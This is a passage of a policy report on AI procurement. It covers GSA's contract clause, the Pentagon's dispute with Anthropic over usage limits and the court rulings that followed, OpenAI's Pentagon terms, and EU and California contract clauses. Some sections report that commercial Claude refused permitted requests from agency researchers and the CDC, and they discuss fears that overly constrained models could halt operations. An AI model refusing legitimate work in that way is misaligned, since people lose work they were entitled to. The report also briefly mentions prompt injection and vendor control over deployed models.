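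The ban on training has a similar drawback because it could make a shared safeguard a little worse. If a developer finds a new kind of prompt injection in government traffic, it may need permission before using that example to improve the filters that protect everyone else. The government has good reasons for these rules, since its prompts may contain personal records or unpublished plans.

### Foreign rules and foreign models

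The March draft also required vendors to disclose changes they made to comply with a "non-U.S. federal government" framework or a commercial one, such as an industry's own security standard. The quoted phrase could mean a foreign government's rules, but it was easy to read too broadly, as any rules that did not come from the US federal government. Under that reading, a vendor that changed its model to comply with Californian law would have had to report it.

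MeriTalk describes the final duty as covering changes made for foreign governments. A developer that adjusted a model to comply with the EU's AI Act would have to report the change if it affected the model sold to the US government. The duty does not forbid such changes, but if officials treated them all with suspicion, developers would have a reason to keep safeguards required in Europe out of their American products.

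GSA has greatly relaxed its restrictions on foreign components. The March ban covered any component made, developed or controlled by a non-US entity, including open-source software that a vendor might have used for years. Contractors must now "maximize" their use of US systems. They don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of certain open-source components or of "fully open" models, whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public.

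Open-weight models do not qualify for that exception, because their developers publish the weights without the training code and data. Outsiders can run such a model but cannot fully inspect how the developer made it. The exclusion makes sense if GSA is worried about something hidden in training, but it covers many of the open models that companies use.

### Who is responsible for the developer's conduct?

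The March draft made the main contractor responsible for every AI provider behind its product. In June GSA divided those providers into four roles and wrote a separate clause for each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that the duties would still apply to companies that had no part in the main contract. Pullin and colleagues added that some of these companies might not know they were supporting government work.

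Under the final clause, flow-down depends on whether a company handles government data. A developer that hosts its model and receives officials' prompts would normally be covered. A developer that publishes open weights and never sees the prompts probably would not be, though the contractor running the model would still have its own duties under the clause.

Contractors must make their best efforts to vet covered subcontractors, which is more manageable than guaranteeing a developer's conduct. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that they can show this with flow-down terms, statements from the subcontractors and records of their checks. Mondaq found a drafting problem in the clause, which still refers to the four roles from June even though GSA removed their definitions and the related clauses.

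### Who changed what

The definition of government usage context is the clearest example of a commenter influencing the text. Tillipman proposed three questions at GSA's listening session in July: whether the information exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government works, and, if no single record does so, whether several records together could. GSA's definition covers nearly the same questions. She also wanted a rule for when a vendor may reuse a general lesson learned from government work. The final clause partly addresses this by letting vendors keep ownership of general improvements that neither contain nor reveal government data.

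GSA's change to the flow-down also closely matches a request from Nvidia, whose external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations should follow the data rather than the model's authorship. But PSC (2026), a contractors' association, had also objected that the June flow-down was unworkable for developers of open-weight models. GSA may have been responding to both, or to other companies with the same complaint.

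Both industry and civil society criticized the neutrality duty. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, wanted to limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts, which would be easier to meet. The civil society groups EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn named the unbiased AI principles as one of their main concerns in a joint letter. CDT and EFF worried about officials imposing political views. GSA's final wording in September, "reasonable efforts", comes close to the Alliance's proposal, and the September text went some way towards satisfying both sides.

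Other critics got less of what they wanted. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, but GSA went ahead with it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, welcomed many of the final changes but said some terms could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

### When the clause applies

Contracting officers had to use the clause in new solicitations from 19 October 2026 and could use it earlier. They may also add it to an existing contract. In that case, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), the memo through which GSA issues these changes, requires "appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor must get something of value in return.

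GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule through Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November 2026. A refresh updates the standing solicitation, and GSA then sends the same change to existing contract holders in a mass modification. So the clause would reach many current vendors at once, rather than as each contract came up for renewal.

GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but FedScoop reported that GSA had not set dates. GSA does not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of the changes, and Koses encourages the public to use AI tools to make one. The clause will remain in force as a class deviation until GSA withdraws it or adds it to its permanent regulations.

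## What happened when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on use?

GSA dropped its any-lawful-purpose licence while its clause was still a draft. The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic to accept a similar term since autumn 2025 and did not drop its demand. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to ban the company from all federal work. Two courts then reviewed the Pentagon's action and reached opposite results within a month of each other.

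### The contracts of July 2025

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed similar contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Many details became public only in September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site had obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, through a freedom of information lawsuit it pursued with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

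The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". They also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's plans for AI and forecast the risks of future models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". The Pentagon was therefore also paying for advice on what the models could safely do.

Anthropic was already an established supplier when the dispute began. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the company's relationship with the Pentagon, and the facts it sets out were largely undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which had taken 18 months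 of vetting.

Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system attacks without a human making the decision.

Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon followed those two limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or read the risk score that software in Claude Gov gave each one. Bloomberg News later asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

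### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

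Amodei spent the winter exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could have grave consequences. A better model might remove that objection.

Amodei's main objection to surveillance was that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. If an agency bought a year of location records for a million phones, human analysts could follow only a few of the owners, but a model might reconstruct the daily movements of all of them, perhaps without breaking any law. Amodei also worried that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

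The two sides disagreed about what the limits would mean during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role beyond enforcing its usage policy. The offer of exceptions made the limits more flexible, but it also illustrated the Pentagon's fear that a commander would have to wait for a company to answer the phone.

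Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government contracts on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

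### The ban

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

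Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) lets agencies exclude a company both as a main contractor and as a subcontractor.

The record the government gave Lin contained only one analysis of the risk, a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grown again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and told him "we are very close here".

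The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among the agencies that obeyed Trump within a week by cutting off Claude or beginning to do so. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

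That loss would be at least ten times the Pentagon contract's maximum value. But Anthropic made the estimate for its own lawsuit, and Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, before anyone could see how many customers would leave.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal hours after publicly backing Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). He later called the deal "definitely rushed".

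The next day OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed three "red lines", under which its technology must not be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two are very close to Anthropic's limits. But the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI tried to protect its red lines in other ways.

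Critics argued that the contract still left room for mass surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed to the wording but not yet formally signed it.

The table compares Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon with the terms that OpenAI published.

| | Anthropic, before the ban | OpenAI, with the March wording |
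|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses that the policy does not prohibit | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | Ban on mass surveillance | Ban on intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws", including with bought personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Ban on independently directing weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
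| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit reported | Ban where the same authorities require a human decision |
| Control after delivery | None; Anthropic cannot see prompts or change a deployed model | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, with filters that it can update |
| Vendor's staff | No monitoring role reported | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances |

Anthropic's limits applied whether or not a law forbade the same thing, so they would have covered a gap in the law or a change in it. But Anthropic had no way of finding out what officials did with Claude, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its promise. The word "mass" in the limit on mass surveillance also leaves room for argument about how many people an agency may watch.

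OpenAI's sentence on weapons mostly restates existing rules. It applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon stopped requiring a human to approve attacks by a certain kind of drone, and no law or regulation required human control, the sentence would no longer prohibit OpenAI's model from directing that drone.

OpenAI says this cannot happen because its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published text partly supports that. The testing requirement cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but the wording on human control has no date. The unpublished parts of the contract may fill this gap.

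A contract limit that only repeats the law still gives the vendor some protection. If the Pentagon used OpenAI's model to break a surveillance law, it would also breach its contract, and OpenAI says it could then end the agreement. A vendor without such a clause might have to keep serving a customer it believed was breaking the law.

The March wording on surveillance goes further than the February text. It prohibits tracking Americans with personal data that the government has bought, as in the example of the million phones. However, it covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it would not clearly cover Amodei's other worry, that a model might gather more than its user intended.

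The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit may be the easiest to apply, because OpenAI only has to know which agency is using the model, not what the agency is doing with it.

OpenAI relies mainly on its technical controls. It runs the model on cloud servers rather than handing over a copy, operates its own filters and keeps cleared staff involved. It argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. The arrangement does make such weapons harder to build, but a drone with a data link could in principle take instructions from a distant server. Filters are a less convincing safeguard against surveillance, which is hard to recognise from a request alone.

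These controls make the Pentagon's choice of vendor look odd. The Pentagon had said it feared that a company might interfere with a model during an operation. Anthropic could not do that with Claude Gov, but a company that runs the model and updates its filters might be able to. The Pentagon may have accepted the arrangement because OpenAI had agreed to all lawful purposes, or because another part of the contract restricts when OpenAI may block a request.

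### Redactions and a disputed draft

The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI contract document of 27 February. That section might explain who can stop what. The government also redacted the descriptions of new products and services that it added to the contracts after July 2025, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

Another document, a version of the contract labelled P00003, caused a public argument. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that it describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February indicates that they agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

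OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that OpenAI rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. The Pentagon denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told the reporters within hours to disregard that, and later said that it was not the final version.

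The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one, because both parties deny it and the government's lawyer withdrew the only confirmation. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading on Mission Models that could help settle the matter, but the government blacked out the text.

The wording matters because OpenAI has publicly said it would not supply "guardrails off" models or remove important safeguards to improve performance on national security work. A model trained to refuse less would not necessarily break that promise. Claude Gov shows why an agency might want such a model. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had to fix the problem. But if OpenAI's model refuses fewer requests, the company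 has to rely more on its filters and staff to enforce its red lines.

### The San Francisco judgment

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each law involved had its own route for a challenge. In San Francisco, it contested Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252. Judge Lin ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on 27 August.

Section 3252 applies only to the risk that an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California interpreted this to mean hidden acts, such as planting malicious code. But Anthropic had openly stated the terms on which it would sell. The court held that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

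The technical case for the designation had also failed. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government stopped defending its claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build something harmful into a future model. Lin answered that many defence software vendors could do the same. The government was left with its statement that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

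The law also requires the defense secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth stated the conclusion but gave no reasons, and his letters to congressional committees did not discuss alternatives. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do that.

Lin also found two constitutional violations. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Lin relied heavily on government officials' statements, including Hegseth's reference to a "master class in arrogance" and Michael's complaints about the press.

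The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had quietly refused the term. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised its work. She also cited a court filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the government's contractual rights. She took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had signed.

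The government also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. It had labeled Anthropic a security risk and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling the company the reasons or letting it respond. Lin thought a hearing would have been useful, since Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models.

The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Anthropic lost a separate claim about the limits of the president's powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI vendor.

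### The Washington judgment

On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under FASCSA by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The court had signalled its view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability might be enough to justify the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a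 fundamental black box".

Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate" in FASCSA, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that the word takes its meaning from those before it and so requires bad intent. The majority disagreed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Henderson thought FASCSA required malicious intent, just as section 3252 does.

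The majority found Hegseth's fear reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. The court cited Claude's refusals to researchers at one agency and a military operation that, according to Steptoe's summary, Anthropic had said would violate its terms.

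Lin gave a quite different account of what may be the same incident. She said an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude while talking to another vendor, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael himself wrote in a memo that the existing terms clearly permitted the use he complained about. The refusals are a better example of unreliability, although they came from the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had dealt with them.

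Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes how far the majority's reasoning could extend. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply an updated version. By that standard, the firm argues, a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for unpaid bills might also be a supply chain risk.

Both courts can be right about the statutes, because the two statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The courts' positions on the Constitution are much harder to reconcile.

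| Question | San Francisco | Washington majority |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it needed one before the designation | Yes, it received prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards |
| Was there an emergency? | The government had not shown one | Yes, the Iran war began within days |

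Part of the disagreement over motive may come from what each court was reviewing. Lin had to judge Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which were full of insults about Anthropic's politics, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the formal decision under FASCSA. But Hegseth had announced the designation in his post, so the contract dispute and the public one seem less separate than the majority held. Lin's explanation also accounts better for the boycott, which went well beyond what the Pentagon needed to replace a supplier.

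Anthropic's Pentagon business remained at risk despite its court win in San Francisco. The D.C. Circuit's decision did not revive Trump's government-wide ban or Hegseth's boycott, but contractors may have to find and report any Anthropic products they use in Pentagon work, and stop using them there if told to. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to ban the products broadly.

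On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives this one better odds than usual because of the dissent, the conflict with Lin's decision and the importance of the issue.

### The case for each side

The government's case starts from democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrict the military, but nobody elected Anthropic. If existing law allows too much surveillance, Congress can change it. A company that writes its own limits into a contract is deciding a public question privately. Some people who strongly distrust military AI share this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that she worried about corporations making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately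 state obligations".

The government also needs to know that its tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a vendor creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical system. A contract term can cause hesitation even if the vendor cannot shut the system off. An officer who is unsure whether a task counts as "mass" surveillance may call a lawyer, who may then call the company. A model trained to follow the vendor's limits could also refuse a borderline request that the contract allows. If several vendors had different usage policies, the military would have to keep track of separate rules for each tool.

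Anthropic's case begins with its right to decline a sale. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another vendor. A supplier that believes its product will fail at a task has good reason to say so, just as a helicopter maker publishes a maximum load. The Pentagon had even contracted with the four companies for warnings about the risks of their models. It could reject this warning, but punishing Anthropic for giving it would make future warnings less likely.

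Anthropic's argument about surveillance is more political, because it concerns what the government should do rather than what Claude can do reliably. But Congress can still close the gap in the law that Anthropic pointed out, and until Congress acts, a company has no general duty to help the government use that gap.

Many people with government experience took Anthropic's side in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists supporting briefs from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, former senior national security officials, and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity. The docket labels only one brief as supporting the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. The briefs don't measure wider opinion, but they show that people with experience running a military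 shared the objections.

The government's arguments about control and reliability are good reasons for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. They also partly support keeping Claude out of weapons systems that other contractors build, where the Pentagon might depend on it without having chosen it. They do little to justify stopping the Treasury from using Claude, and nothing to justify a boycott by companies whose business with Anthropic is unrelated to the military.

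### What Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI hoped its own agreement would become a reference point for other AI companies. The Pentagon also planned a working group with the leading labs and cloud providers.

Google and xAI soon reached their own agreements to put their models on classified networks, according to The Intercept. Neither company answered The Intercept's questions about the contracts. The documents on the two companies that the government had released by September contained nothing like OpenAI's "System Oversight" section, but the only released document that covered classified networks was OpenAI's. Google and xAI may therefore have received OpenAI's terms, negotiated different ones, or accepted all lawful uses with no added limits.

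The any-lawful-use term seems to have become the Pentagon's standard, but the dispute did not create it. Hegseth's January memo had already required it in every contract for AI services, and OpenAI accepted it in a contract with far more published limits than most. The dispute showed vendors that if they refuse the term, the Pentagon may try to exclude them from other companies' defence work as well as their own, and that at least one appeals court will allow this.

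OpenAI's experience also shows that vendors can still get some limits into a contract. The Pentagon accepted a ban on using bought data to track Americans only days after signing a contract that did not mention it. The change followed public criticism rather than a threat to withdraw. Whether the Pentagon would accept a limit that explicitly prohibits a lawful use is less clear. OpenAI's wording leaves this untested because it presents the ban as consistent with existing law, so the Pentagon can say it gave up nothing and OpenAI can say it kept its red line.

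## What do purchasing rules outside the US federal government ask for?

Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 30 March 2026 told California officials to consider which safeguards AI vendors should have to explain before selling to the state. The order came four days after a federal judge suspended the Trump administration's measures against Anthropic, and it said California would judge such measures for itself. The European Commission had already written much more detailed model contract terms for public bodies that buy AI.

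Britain, Australia and Japan have also published guidance or model terms for buying AI. Britain's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary plans for cooperation rather than purchase contracts.

### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are an optional template that a public body can attach to a contract. They bind a vendor only if it signs a contract that includes them, and the Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position. The first version came out in September 2023. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* dates the current version, which follows the EU's AI Act, to 5 March 2025.

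The Act calls AI "high-risk" if it could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, such as a system that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes a lighter template for other purchases. An office chatbot would probably need only the lighter template. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells expected the same of most purchases. He was writing about an earlier draft, when it seemed that AI providers might assess for themselves whether a use was high-risk, and he worried that public buyers would also choose whichever template suited them.

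The high-risk version is demanding. If a city buys a system that recommends which families should get housing benefit first, the supplier must, before delivery, identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as staff approving every recommendation unread. It must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, in the city's own offices if the city asks. It must also check its data for bias and correct what it finds. City staff must be able to reject a recommendation or stop the system, and the system must keep automatic logs.

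The city can audit the supplier once a year, and again after any substantial change to the system. The supplier has to open its premises and make its staff available for interviews. The city may hire an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. The city pays the auditor and normally pays the supplier a reasonable fee for cooperating, but the supplier loses that fee if the audit finds it broke the contract. A supplier that does not fix the defects in time is in default.

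These rights are much stronger than those in GSA's clause, which lets the government test a model but does not provide for inspections at the developer's offices. The supplier still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, however. The template also leaves the annexes on accuracy, transparency, human oversight and security blank, so the city must decide what to put in them.

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue that public bodies rarely turn principles such as human oversight into explicit requirements, which leaves the vendor to decide how staff and the system will work together. They suggest clauses that a buyer can check. For example, a contract for a case-handling system could require that staff be able to override every recommendation and that the system log both the recommendation and the final decision.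 An official can check these features before accepting the product, whereas "appropriate oversight" is too vague to check. Abbasi and colleagues have not tested whether such clauses lead to better systems.

The clauses fit a purpose-built system better than one that runs on a frontier model. They cover all the data used to develop the system, and the supplier must hand over its own and third parties' data sets on request, unless an annex says otherwise. A small company that built the housing tool on ChatGPT does not have OpenAI's training data, and OpenAI would almost certainly refuse to share it. The city would have to exclude that data in the annex, or the company would be promising something it could not deliver.

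The contract is based on an "intended purpose", which the city specifies and which the supplier's instructions and sales material also help define. If the city later used the housing system to look for fraud, a use the supplier had not tested, the supplier's promises about risk would be worth much less, but the template does not require the city to stop. No clause deals directly with the vendor's usage policy. The Commission has therefore avoided the question that the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over, perhaps because a buyer who has to name a purpose in advance has less need of a licence for every lawful purpose.

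### California's contract terms

Some of California's rules already bind vendors. Under the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), a bidder must tell the state in writing if it plans to supply generative AI, or to use it in a way that materially affects a state system, the risk to the state or the work itself. A bidder that fails to disclose this may be disqualified. The agency's chief information officer then assesses the risk, and the state can reject a bid it considers too risky.

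The State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language* explains that a contract must include a further set of terms if the risk is moderate or high. Vendors cannot change these terms without the state's approval. The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) are two pages long and deal mostly with data. The vendor must measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of its training data and of the system's output, and share the results with the state. The state can audit the training data and output at any time with reasonable notice. It also gets free access to security logs.

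A frontier developer would find one of these terms hard to accept. The vendor must share its measurements and "the underlying data" when the state asks. Read literally, this term could let California ask to see the text used to train a developer's main model, which developers treat as a trade secret. Confidentiality duties would apply to the audit, but they may not reassure a company that has never shown this material to any customer.

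The Special Provisions also require a watermark or other digital label on AI-generated material that materially affects the work delivered to the state. They do not mention dangerous capabilities, a way to stop the system, or the vendor's limits on use. A vendor could satisfy them with a model that had very weak safeguards against misuse.

### Newsom's order

The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) comes closer to misuse. It gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications in which a vendor would "attest to and explain" its policies and safeguards. The order lists three subjects:

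- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material
- models that display harmful bias, or that lack controls to reduce it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance and detention.

California's executive order on procurement calls for recommendations from officials, and no certification based on them appears to have come into use by mid-November. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) is therefore premature in describing the order as establishing new requirements for companies. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to review existing contracts. The order covers vendors from anywhere in the country.

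Even once finished, the certification might require little of a vendor. The phrase "attest to and explain" suggests that the company would describe its own safeguards and vouch for the description, which it could do by copying text from its usage policy. The order does not specify what would happen to a vendor with a poor explanation, and the certification's effect would depend on that.

Another part of the order could affect vendors more. It required state officials to recommend ways to avoid contracts with companies that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. If a court ruled that a vendor had broken the law by helping a federal agency track protesters, the vendor could lose its contracts with California, which would give it a reason to care about how its federal customers behave.

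WTOP News' *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* (2026) reported that the order also responds to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. When the federal government designates a company a supply chain risk, California's chief information security officer must review the decision. If the officer finds it improper, the state will issue guidance so that its departments can easily keep buying from the company. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presented this as a way to separate the state's purchasing decisions from the federal government's if necessary.

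The review covers only "new" designations, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic nearly four weeks earlier. California could still buy Claude without a review because the designation restricts Pentagon contracts, not state ones. On 29 June the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) announced that state agencies and local governments could buy Claude at half price, with free training and help from Anthropic's developers. Departments can choose whether to buy it, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026).

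The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) called Claude the first AI tool available across the whole state government. California picked it a month before officials were due to recommend what AI vendors should certify, so the new certification cannot have influenced the choice. The state may still have considered safeguards, since its existing contract rules were in place.

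### How the terms compare

| | EU high-risk clauses | California's Special Provisions | Certifications proposed in California's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on vendors? | Only if the buyer puts them in the contract | Yes, for moderate- and high-risk generative AI | Not yet |
| Required safeguards | Risk management, testing, bias checks, human control, cybersecurity | Protection of data and prompts, labels on AI-generated material | None specified; vendors explain their own |
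| Audit rights | Yearly and after substantial changes, with access to premises and staff | Training data and output, at any time with reasonable notice | None mentioned |
| Transparency | Technical documents and logs for the buyer; audit conclusions may be public | Disclosure of AI in the bid; quality measurements and security logs for the state | A statement about policies and safeguards |
| Vendor's limits on use | No clause; the contract names an intended purpose | No clause | No rule, but vendors would explain how they prevent misuse |

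The last row differs most from federal practice. The Pentagon treats a vendor's limits as an obstacle, while California's order treats them as something a responsible vendor should be able to describe. But neither California nor the Commission promises to obey those limits. If a California agency wanted to do something lawful that Anthropic's usage policy forbids, the order would not settle whether the agency or Anthropic prevailed.

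### When two buyers' terms conflict

A vendor that sells to European, Californian and US federal buyers can often meet all their terms by building to the strictest ones. A stop button added for a European city does no harm to an American agency. GSA's clause gives vendors 72 hours to report a security incident, and in November a panel of experts advising Governor Newsom recommended a 48-hour limit for critical AI safety incidents. If that became law, a developer could likewise run one reporting system on the shorter deadline, as long as it checked which incidents each rule covers.

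One product can serve both European and American buyers even on bias, where their rules seem harder to reconcile. The EU clauses require suppliers to "detect, prevent and mitigate" biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. President Trump's order on "woke AI" directs US agencies to avoid models with deliberate ideological judgements built in. If a model that ranks job applicants gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, a supplier that corrects the error satisfies the EU clauses and also makes the model more accurate, in line with the American principles.

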